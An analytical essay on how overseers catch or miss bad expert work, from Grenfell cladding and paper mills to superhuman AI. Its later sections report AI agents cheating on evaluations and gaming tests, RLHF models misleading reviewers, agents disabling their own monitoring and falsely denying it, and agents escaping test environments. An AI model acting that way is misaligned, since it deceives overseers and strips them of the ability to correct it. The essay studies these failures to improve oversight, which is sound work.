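Arconic made the cladding panels, which had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns. The report calls the panels "extremely dangerous" when folded into box-like cassettes. Global Insulation's *Final report on Grenfell Tower fire released* says the inquiry accused Arconic of hiding "very poor" fire-test results from certification bodies and the public. According to The Independent, the concealment lasted from 2005 until after the fire.

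Meanwhile, the panels had a respectable certificate, issued in January 2008 by the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which assesses building products. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* records that in April 2014 Arconic sent a copy of the six-year-old certificate to the cladding subcontractor to support using the panels at Grenfell.

Hiding bad results has much the same effect as making fifty attempts. If a company tests several versions of a product and shows a certifier only the best result, the certifier can't tell whether the product passed its only test or just one of ten. The certifier could prevent this by requiring companies to register every test before they run it, as long as companies can't test in secret elsewhere.

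Celotex made insulation used on Grenfell Tower. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* reports the inquiry's finding that the company "embarked on a dishonest scheme" to mislead customers so that it could enter the high-rise market. The inquiry also found that the Building Research Establishment, a testing organisation, was "complicit" in the case of this product. An overseer who helps a company manipulate a test does more harm than one who leaves something unchecked, because everyone else will take the result as independent.

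Building control officers, who check that building work complies with the regulations, were supposed to be a further safeguard. The Construction Index's *Grenfell conclusions systematic dishonesty and widespread incompetence* lists the local council among those the inquiry blamed, along with Local Authority Building Control, which represents councils' building control departments and also certified products. If a manufacturer's brochure, a certificate and a test report all depended on what the manufacturer had chosen to disclose, together they were little better evidence than one of them alone, though a council officer who received them might reasonably have seen three sources in agreement.

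### Papers for sale

Paper mills come closest to the calculation about fifty attempts. They mass-produce poor or invented research and sell it, often as places on a paper's author list. Their customers want publications because universities and hospitals count them when deciding whom to hire and promote. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes the process behind Goodhart's law. Science became too large and specialised for people to judge one another's contributions directly, so institutions relied on proxies such as citation scores and journal rankings, which then became targets.

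Richardson and colleagues collected 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles from lists that experts had compiled. The annual number was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for scientific articles in general. The researchers acknowledge that some of this growth may be due to people looking harder. Journals had retracted only 28.7% of the suspected articles that the researchers could trace in a large publication database.

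Paper mills can try many journals, and they lose little when one rejects a paper. Researchers followed a business called ARDA, whose website listed journals in which it could guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a major index of research, included 39 of the journals on ARDA's 2020 list and later dropped 13 of them. The usual rate was about one journal in 200. When Scopus dropped a group of these journals, ARDA removed them from its list and added others.

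The content was sometimes absurd. A journal about HIV care carried an article on roasting hazelnuts. Anyone who compared the two titles could have seen that something was wrong. The scheme worked because the people who should have compared them either weren't looking or were taking part.

Richardson and colleagues found signs of such cooperation at *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. They flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Part of that gap is inevitable, because the researchers flagged editors partly for having many retractions. But the pattern was unlikely to be due to chance, and 25 of the 45 had also written articles that the journal retracted. One group of editors sent most of their own submissions to one another.

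### Why most checks survive

Most professionals don't try to beat the check, partly because failed attempts usually cost money. Suppose a false result is worth $10,000 to the person who gets it accepted. With a 5% chance of success, an attempt is worth $500, so it loses money on average if a convincing fake costs more than that to make. A large fire test is expensive to repeat, but a paper mill can send the same manuscript to another journal for almost nothing.

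Penalties help even when they are uncertain. Let d be the chance that the overseer permanently excludes someone after catching a bad attempt. If a cheat keeps trying until he either succeeds or gets excluded, and each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, his chance of eventual success is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95d)

If nobody ever excludes him, he is certain to succeed. If d is only 10%, his chance drops to about 34%, which is lower than the 39% he would have in 50 unpunished attempts against a check that stops 99% of bad work. If exclusion always follows, his chance is 5%. But a penalty only works this way if it reaches the person making the attempts. Retracting a paper mill's paper embarrasses the named authors but doesn't stop the mill from selling to other customers.

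Costs and penalties do little to deter someone who is confident that the overseer won't see what they are doing. The overseer then needs another way to see the work. Whistleblowers see it from inside, as did the office manager whose lawsuit ended Farid Fata's false cancer diagnoses. Audits can examine work done under real conditions instead of in a staged test. Rival experts can look where the official overseer doesn't, and may gain money or reputation by finding a problem.

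The four cases lacked different safeguards:

| Case | What was missing or weak | Who or what exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-surgery report cards | A cost or penalty for refusing a patient; an audit of patients who had no operation | Economists and surveys of doctors |
| Volkswagen | Official tests on the road; an early whistleblower | University researchers |
| Grenfell Tower | Independent rival experts; an effective whistleblower | A fatal fire and a public inquiry |
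| Paper mills | Costly attempts; penalties that reached the sellers; in some places, reluctance to cheat | Volunteer critics and other researchers |

Most professionals' reluctance to cheat may matter more than any other safeguard. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of American scientists in which 0.2% of mid-career and 0.5% of early-career scientists admitted to falsifying data in the previous three years. People under-report their own fraud, but even if the true rates were ten times as high, most scientists would be honest. An overseer can then trust most of what she reads and investigate the exceptions.

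She can't do that where cheating is normal. In a survey of medical residents at large hospitals in south-west China, 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let someone else write theirs, or written papers for others. That category is much broader than falsifying data, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable. But a journal that received papers mainly from such a group could not treat fraud as a rare exception, and its honest authors would be competing with people who had bought their publications.

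### The cases nobody has found

One can read these scandals as evidence that oversight is robust. If elaborate schemes keep coming to light, perhaps few stay hidden for long. A university team exposed Volkswagen despite the company's enormous resources and clever device. Journals are retracting fake papers in growing numbers. Economists detected what New York's surgeons were doing by looking at the patients the surgeons had turned away.

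Nobody can count the schemes that are still hidden. Four known cases imply about five in total if 80% of schemes eventually come to light, but about 40 if 10% do, and the known cases look the same either way.

The routine check did not expose the problem in any of the four cases, which also counts against the optimistic reading. Volkswagen's cars were on sale for about seven years before the company confessed, and Arconic's concealment lasted twelve years. If Grenfell Tower had never caught fire, its cladding would still have had a certificate, so discovery there depended on the harm that the check was supposed to prevent.

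Overseers can estimate some of what they have missed by examining a random sample closely, whether or not anyone has complained. Bik and colleagues did this with images in published papers and found suspicious duplicates far more often than journals retracted articles. Another method uses two independent searches. If one finds 40 frauds and the other finds 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total is

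40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the searches found 58 different frauds, so an estimated 42 remain. But the estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy cases. Two teams looking for duplicated photographs will flag many of the same papers, and neither will find a fake that contains no photographs.

The pessimistic reading is clearly better for paper mills. Richardson and colleagues report a consensus among experts that the vast majority of fake papers remain undetected, and they expect journals to retract only about a quarter of those that are suspected. No comparable estimate exists for rigged product tests or for surgeons who refuse risky patients. The Volkswagen case shows that a simple measurement can expose an elaborate deception, but the researchers had to make that measurement somewhere the company had not prepared for.

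## Does the case for a minimum standard carry over to superhuman AI?

Most surgeons, engineers and scientists do decent work, even though the people who oversee them miss a lot of the bad work. Perhaps humans could oversee superhuman AI in the same way, by condemning clear failures without trying to grade the rest. The argument has four premises:

1. Overseers can recognise serious failures in work they could not do or rank.
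2. Work that passes is mostly good for other reasons, such as training, motive and reputation.
3. Those under review do not search for what overseers miss.
4. Sanctions deter or remove those who do bad work.

If all four premises are true, policing failures could be enough. The premise about searching is the weakest, because developers train AI systems partly by rewarding work that reviewers approve of, which is a search for whatever reviewers will accept.

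The premises also depend on one another. Suppose 2% of the work is bad and overseers catch 80% of that. Then about 0.4% of the work that passes is bad. If half of the work is bad and overseers still catch 80% of it, 17% of what passes is bad. If the bad work also looks so convincing that they catch only 10% of it, the figure rises to 47%. A check may therefore seem to work well on human professionals mostly because they rarely do bad work.

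### What human institutions depend on

Every institution that oversees experts needs most of the work to be good before anyone checks it. Medical schools produce competent surgeons, and a licensing board only has to deal with the exceptions. Beyond that, each institution leans on some of the premises more than others:

| Institution | What it depends on most | Where that is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice courts | Peers recognising negligence | Doctors often disagree about the same records |
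| Licensing boards | Sanctions removing dangerous doctors | Many doctors whose hospitals restricted them never face board action |
| Lists of never events | Anyone recognising the failure | The lists omit most serious harm |
| Prescriptive building codes | Officials recognising a broken rule | Features that each pass can be dangerous together |
| Peer review of designs | Engineers recognising a flaw | Reviewers may see only a summary or one component |
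| Scientific journals | Authors not searching for a lax reviewer | Paper mills try one journal after another |
| Published surgical death rates | Surgeons not choosing patients to improve their figures | Some probably turn away risky patients |

### Why it might work

Checking work is often easier than doing it. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of sport, where spectators who could never play professionally can see who is winning. People can also choose a smartphone without being able to build one. A reader may never find a particular bug in a large computer program alone, but can easily confirm it if somebody points to the line and supplies an input that makes the program fail.

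Leike admits that judging work isn't always easier than producing it. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your real signature. But he thinks judging is easier in academic research, including *alignment research*, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. If judging a good idea were as hard as having it, nobody could persuade a colleague who hadn't already thought of it.

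Organisations also supervise experts who often make mistakes. In *Supervising unreliable experts*, yondonfu lists the usual methods as reporting hierarchies, peer review, retrospectives and red teams, which try to break a colleague's work. These methods also teach the supervisor. A manager who sits in on enough design reviews learns which questions expose a weak design, even if she never becomes a designer.

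AI systems are easier to examine than surgeons. An overseer may wait years for the 390 operations needed to identify a poor surgeon. She could give an AI system 390 test cases in an afternoon, then change one detail in each and run them again, logging every action the system takes. Copies of the same system are also nearly identical, so what she learns from one mostly applies to the others. These advantages are much smaller for tasks where nobody knows the right answers.

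An overseer can also be stricter with an AI system than with a surgeon, because wrongly rejecting a good answer only means running the system again, while wrongly condemning a good surgeon can end a career. She could therefore reject anything that looks slightly doubtful. But this works only if the system sometimes gets the task right. If it never does and she keeps running it until something passes, the work she accepts will be bad.

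### Recognising an unfamiliar failure

Much of the debate about these premises concerns handing alignment research over to AI. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that the main obstacle to delegating mental work is the client's ignorance. He illustrates this with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The clients know too little to see that the request makes no sense.

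A client in that position may also accept work that only looks right. Wentworth thinks this is worse than an obvious failure because the client can't see what went wrong, and so can't fix it or learn from it.

A reviewer argues under Wentworth's post that he neglects how much easier it is to understand an idea than to invent it. If understanding were not generally easier, the reviewer says, someone who had completely solved alignment would be no more convincing than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer still thinks delegation needs a cautious developer who moves one step at a time, because a reckless one would probably follow reckless advice from its own AI.

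In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) expects that if he thoroughly researched his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, he would find flaws that he had never thought to look for and would gladly have paid to avoid. He expects AI systems' alignment research to be bad in similar ways, but he still puts a significant probability on successfully handing most of that research to AI.

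The household goods are better evidence against quality judgment than against a minimum standard. Someone with a mediocre keyboard may not realise that better ones exist, but she will notice if hers gives her an electric shock. But some serious dangers are also hidden. The residents of Grenfell Tower could not tell by looking at their cladding that it would burn.

Clients also get good results for reasons that might not apply to superhuman AI. Much of what they buy is standardised, like a simple will, so thousands of earlier customers have already exposed the common faults. For less standard work, other experts can often tell when a colleague is doing it badly, even if the client can't. A new kind of reactor designed by a superhuman AI would have neither safeguard.

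Checking can also be harder than doing. A comment under Wentworth's later post observes that a producer can stay within methods they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever the producer chose. An engineer who knows only steel can design a safe steel bridge, but she may not be able to check a design that uses a new composite.

That problem gets worse if AI systems make mistakes that people don't. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI doing research that writes a test for *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. It saves the test in a file with "scheming" in the name, which the system under test can see. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it, even though it would be trivial to fix.

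Reviewers of bridge designs already know which calculations to ask for. Overseers of AI could build similar lists by testing systems and recording each new kind of failure. Such a list would catch the filename mistake the second time. But it would always lag behind, and each more capable system might fail in new ways.

How much an overseer can recognise also depends on the field. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate them. They can judge some work by a number that should go up, such as a program's speed. In ordinary science, they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debates, they mostly have to think about the arguments, and they have a much poorer record of reaching agreement.

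A minimum standard is most promising for the first two kinds of work. An overseer who doesn't understand the theory behind an AI-designed bridge can still load a model of it until it breaks. She has no similar test for an AI's proposal to reform a country's constitution. Leike likewise doubts that anyone has a good system for judging economic policy. Carlsmith thinks most alignment research resembles ordinary science, but some resembles philosophy.

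### Reasons to trust what passes

Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A detective who hears a long, consistent alibi tends to believe it, partly because few people could invent so much detail without contradicting themselves. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. An employer may be good at catching accidental bugs in an employee's code but poor at catching bugs the employee has hidden. Her checks are still adequate if she has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any.

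Human professionals provide a lot of this second kind of evidence. A surgeon has trained for years under other surgeons, usually wants the patient to live, and depends on his reputation among colleagues who see him work. An overseer who finds nothing wrong with an operation is therefore relying on much more than her own inspection.

A common reply to Wentworth is that if people can't recognise good alignment research when an AI produces it, they couldn't recognise it from human researchers either, so leaving the research to humans wouldn't help. Carlsmith accepts part of this but points out that people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying. They may lack that evidence about an AI, and would then have to judge the work itself more thoroughly.

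A counting argument supports the same conclusion. Only a small fraction of the possible documents that look like good research are good, so a search for convincing documents will mostly find bad ones. But the same reasoning seems to imply that nearly all human research is persuasive nonsense, which is false. Most scientists search for something true and then make it convincing. Whether the argument applies to an AI system depends on what its training has made it search for.

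Training is also a less reassuring credential for an AI system than for a surgeon, because surgeons learn from people who can already operate, while nobody can already do superhuman work and teach it to an AI. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, calls this worry "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that a system trained by people who don't know how to do the research will repeat their mistakes.

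One response is to test how well good behaviour carries over to harder tasks. Suppose people can judge physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a system on level 1 and see whether it also does well on level 2. If it does, Carlsmith counts that as some evidence about level 3. Developers could also use tools that reveal what a system is trying to do, if such tools become good enough. Nobody can inspect a surgeon's intentions this way, so people who oversee AI might eventually have an advantage over people who oversee surgeons.

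The test has a gap because nobody can check the step from level 2 to level 3, which may differ from the step before it. Bowkis and colleagues add that a system trained to do well on tests of honesty learns only what those tests measure. A scheming system could also behave well whenever it recognised a test. Track records also help only to a limited extent, because a deployed AI system can build up a record of millions of cases, far more than any surgeon, but its developer may replace it within months.

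### Training as a search

A dishonest person can get bad work past a good check by trying fifty times. An AI system can make vastly more attempts during training, which adjusts the system after each batch. If reviewers reward whatever looks right to them, training strengthens the habits that produced it, including any habit of making mistakes they don't notice, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive them.

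Suppose a system makes 100 kinds of mistake equally often, and reviewers notice 80 of those kinds. Training that penalises every mistake they notice could remove those 80 kinds and leave the other 20. The system would then make a fifth as many mistakes, but reviewers would catch none of them. Because they used to catch most of its mistakes, they might reasonably conclude that it had stopped making any.

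Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of pressure concentrates errors where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. They acknowledge that human researchers also write for their peers' approval, so the difference is one of degree. A trainee surgeon learns what senior surgeons notice, but he has only a few years and a few hundred operations to learn it, and other things also shape how he works.

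The example with 100 mistakes also partly supports training on approval, because the system does get better. Making a fifth as many mistakes is an excellent result when translating a menu or drafting a letter, even if nobody notices the rest. But in a reactor design, it matters most whether any of the remaining 20 kinds of mistake could cause a disaster, and the overseer can no longer find that out from her usual check.

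The natural remedy is to keep some checks out of training. The researchers who caught Volkswagen measured its cars' emissions on the road, where the company hadn't prepared for a test. A developer could similarly train the system on one group of reviewers' verdicts and never train it on a second group's. The second group's findings would be much better evidence of what the first group misses.

That separation is hard to maintain. If the second group finds a fault, the developer will want to fix it, and the easiest way is to train against the finding. Even a developer who only discards systems that fail the second check and tries again is selecting for systems that pass it. An overseer therefore needs a supply of new checks and a developer willing to delay a release when a system fails one. Neither helps much if both groups of reviewers miss the same faults.

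### Punishing an AI system

A surgeon fears losing his licence because he wants to keep practising. Whether an AI system has anything comparable to lose depends on the goals it acquired in training, and nobody can yet reliably determine what those are.

The law can't punish an AI agent directly, because AI agents are not legal persons. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup founder who gives three jobs to AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. The agent doing market research might break a website's terms of service, the one building a prototype might infringe a patent, and the one preparing a pitch might mislead investors. It may be hard to hold the founder responsible for what the agents did without instructions.

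Developers have money and reputations to lose, so a legislature could instead make them liable for what their systems do. Punishing them should work about as well as punishing Volkswagen did, because deterrence depends on the chance of discovery. A developer that can't see its system's failures may also fail to prevent them, however large the penalty.

Overseers could remove faulty AI models more effectively than they remove bad human experts. A licensing board has to deal with bad surgeons one at a time, but a developer can withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once, as long as it controls all the copies. Until the developer does so, though, the fault affects every user. If the developer retrains the model instead of withdrawing it, it again faces the problem of training against whatever reviewers noticed.

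Most sanctions also come after the harm. Society accepts this for a single operation because the next patient benefits. Bowkis and colleagues compare this way of learning from mistakes with physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Their mistake did little damage. If people wrongly conclude that a very powerful AI system is safe and deploy it, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

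Google DeepMind has relied on a comparison with human employees in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. As one step, it claimed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no case studies or measurements behind this step and called it "an intuitive analogy".

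The reviewers offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion in losses. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, so the examples show little about how well oversight stops deliberate sabotage. But they show that one change, approved in the ordinary way, can do enormous damage before anybody has time to impose a sanction.

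### Who counts as a peer?

A court that can't judge a surgeon's work asks another surgeon. If no human can do the work an AI does, the only possible reviewers with similar skill are other AI systems, or perhaps another copy of the same one.

Leike proposes building up to such reviewers in steps. People can reliably judge whether a reported bug is real, so they can train an assistant to report bugs. With that assistant's help, they can judge whole programs that they couldn't judge alone, and then train a second assistant on that harder task. In principle, each assistant helps people supervise the next.

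It is hard to know when to trust an assistant. Leike worries that a system will be better than its supervisors at identifying which tasks they can check, so it could behave well on those and do anything on the rest. Carlsmith doubts that such methods can bridge every gap. He thinks a large team of untrained online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces and AI systems debated it for them. Human physicists might be in the same position with superhuman string theory.

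People will need AI reviewers just to keep up with the volume of work. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) models what happens when AI systems produce code faster than people can read it. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, and a team can read 100 changes a day and catches 80% of the faults it reads. If the AI makes 100 changes a day, one fault gets through. If it makes 1,000, the team still catches four, and 46 get through. This is only a model, and Gholinejad develops a tool for governing coding agents, but anyone who relies on human readers will find this problem hard to avoid.

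AI reviewers may all miss the same things, even if they can read everything. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems can share training data, training methods and even *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how a system behaves. They give the example of ten papers that all conclude a new system isn't scheming and all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an overseer initially thinks it equally likely that the system is scheming or not. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the system isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring ones reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten would be reassuring either way. The probability of scheming is then

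(0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. Doctors can share a teacher's mistakes too, but they at least come from many schools.

Overseers could choose AI reviewers from rival developers, or ones deliberately trained in different ways. Rival developers have some reason to expose each other's failures, as opposing experts do in court. But separate companies may use similar data and methods, so the fact that reviewers come from different companies is weak evidence that they are independent.

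It would be better to measure how much the reviewers' errors overlap. Leike describes a way to do part of this, which is to plant a subtle flaw in some copies of a real piece of work and show each reviewer either the original or a flawed copy at random. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20 of 100 planted flaws. If their errors are independent, only about four flaws will get past both. If 18 get past both, the second reviewer has caught only two of the flaws the first missed. Leike's audience raised the problem that a reviewer might learn to tell which flaws were planted, which would make it look better than it is at finding natural ones.

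A human surgeon qualifies as a peer through training and experience, whereas an AI system would have to qualify through results like these, separately for each kind of work. It would have to requalify whenever its developer changed it or the system under review.

A minimum standard has one advantage over a quality judgment when the AI is superhuman. If an AI reviewer reports that a bridge design fails in high winds, engineers can test that claim, even if they could never have found the fault themselves. If it reports that one superhuman design is better than another, they may have to trust it. But most of the time an AI reviewer will report that it found nothing wrong, and people can't test that in the same way. The value of such a report depends on how often the reviewer has caught failures it was not trained to find.

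## What checking of AI work has shown so far

An AI system trained on reviewers' approval may keep the mistakes they don't notice. Researchers saw this in a 2024 experiment with small language models. Later experiments tested how much AI assistants help reviewers, and in 2026 several organisations counted how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheat. Those counts include only detected cheating. Checking has worked much better for mathematical proofs written by AI, because a computer can check every step.

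### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training on approval. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. The reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model they were judging had been through RLHF.

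| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with ratings from a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers approved more answers overall after the training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly any more correct.

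The programming result shows how this can happen. A pilot study had found that reviewers usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's faulty programs often passed every test the reviewers wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Its code was also harder to read. Reviewers spent slightly longer on it than on the earlier model's code (558 seconds against 540), so they were not simply putting in less effort.

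When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of convincing ones, the model improved and misled people far less. The reward had therefore caused the problem, and better checking during training would have prevented much of it. The exact percentages matter less, because the models were small even for 2024 and the people checking the answers had only three minutes, while the doctors who reviewed malpractice files for Studdert and colleagues spent 1.6 hours on each.

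Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model's faulty code. An overseer who tests detectors only on faults introduced on purpose may therefore trust them too much.

### Reviewers with an AI assistant

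AI can help people check AI, but only some kinds of help work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individual reviewers were right 75.1% of the time, the majority view of several reviewers 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%.

The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the people could see the search results and quotations the AI had found.

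Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the quotations and search results did not help overall. When the AI was right, about 85% of their judgments were right, up from 71.3% without help. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than without help. With only the quotations and search results, they did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

In a later round, when the same pool of reviewers had had more practice, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made the reviewers less accurate.

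Even under the best arrangement, the people and the AI together got about 168 sentences wrong. The AI was confident about 1,638 sentences, and its accuracy figures imply that it misjudged about 125 of them, which no human checked. Those account for roughly three-quarters of the remaining mistakes. The researchers could measure this only because careful human raters had already established the right answers, which would not be possible for work that no human can do.

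### Counting the cheats

Some failures are much easier to recognise than a subtle factual error. Developers use the term *reward hacking* for when a system finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An overseer can tell that this is wrong without being able to program as well as the agent.

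*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, respectively.

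Such a wide range, even within one company, suggests that developers can do a lot about cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). It found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and attributed the differences largely to training methods.

Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. The tests asked models to break into a simulated computer system within set rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives rates from 7.8% to 14.1% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Asking the models about the cheating was not a reliable check, because they didn't consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

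A low published rate of cheating is reassuring only if the detector catches most of it. If the detector catches only a tenth, a published rate of 0.8% means a true rate of 8%.

Some evidence suggests that detectors work well on clear cases. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that an AI judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating on programming tasks, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. AISI also tested its detector on examples of cheating that people had found. But such tests can't measure how often a detector misses cheating that people would also miss. AISI calls its own counts lower bounds, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures cover only what its tool detected.

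Closer reading of run records can reveal much more cheating. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the records it examined from a set of hacking tasks called Cybench, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. A later audit, described in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), examined 1,518 hacking runs by 22 models, one run at a time. When the models had not been told not to cheat, 37.1% of their apparent successes involved cheating. Excluding those successes lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so closer reading can't explain the whole difference in their results.

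Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But a list of forbidden methods, like a list of never events, covers only what its writer thought of, and the cheating moved from searching the web towards probing the test's own systems. Four models also cheated more under some of the instructions.

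A model's cheating rate on one test is also a poor guide to its rate on another. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one early set of programming tasks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the low rates on its test more believable. But developers can still train on similar tests, and a model that had only learned to avoid recognisable cheating would also get a low score.

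### Alarms and outsiders

An agent can also interfere with the systems that monitor it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents OpenAI disclosed in October. One agent stopped automatic alerts from reaching the security team during a repair. Another removed a connection to a monitoring system while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it had not. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation.

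When an AI agent switches off a monitor, the failure is easy to condemn because anyone can understand it. It also makes other failures harder to count, since fewer incidents are recorded if nobody notices that the monitor is off.

Sometimes a monitoring tool detects a problem and people don't respond. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Michigan's medical board similarly missed a chance to stop Farid Fata when a nurse reported him.

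In another case, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so anyone who looked at its history could have seen that something was wrong. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks without disclosing it.

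Automated systems have flagged some of these incidents. One raised the alert of 27 June, and AISI's systems raised an alarm when a model tried to reach the institute's own infrastructure through an outside service, after a configuration error had made its test impossible. The Next Web therefore goes a little too far in arguing that people had found such breakouts by manual audits and outside research, and "not once by automated detection". Still, the wiki shows how much a developer's routine monitoring can miss, or at least leave unreported.

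OpenAI has since promised to publish more. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026, came with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so the company still decides which of its failures to disclose. An increase in reports could mean worse behaviour, better detection or more candour.

Developers can also look for failures they never thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses AI models to analyse users' reactions for signs that a model did something wrong. This should work well when a user gets annoyed because the model deleted a file. It works much less well for a credence good such as expert advice, because a user who can't tell that the advice was bad has no reason to complain.

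### Proofs, attacks and a panel

Mathematics is the field in which people have most successfully checked AI work beyond their own ability. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. Its research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about a large body of data. On most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer such a question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs (The Quantum Insider, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, November 2026).

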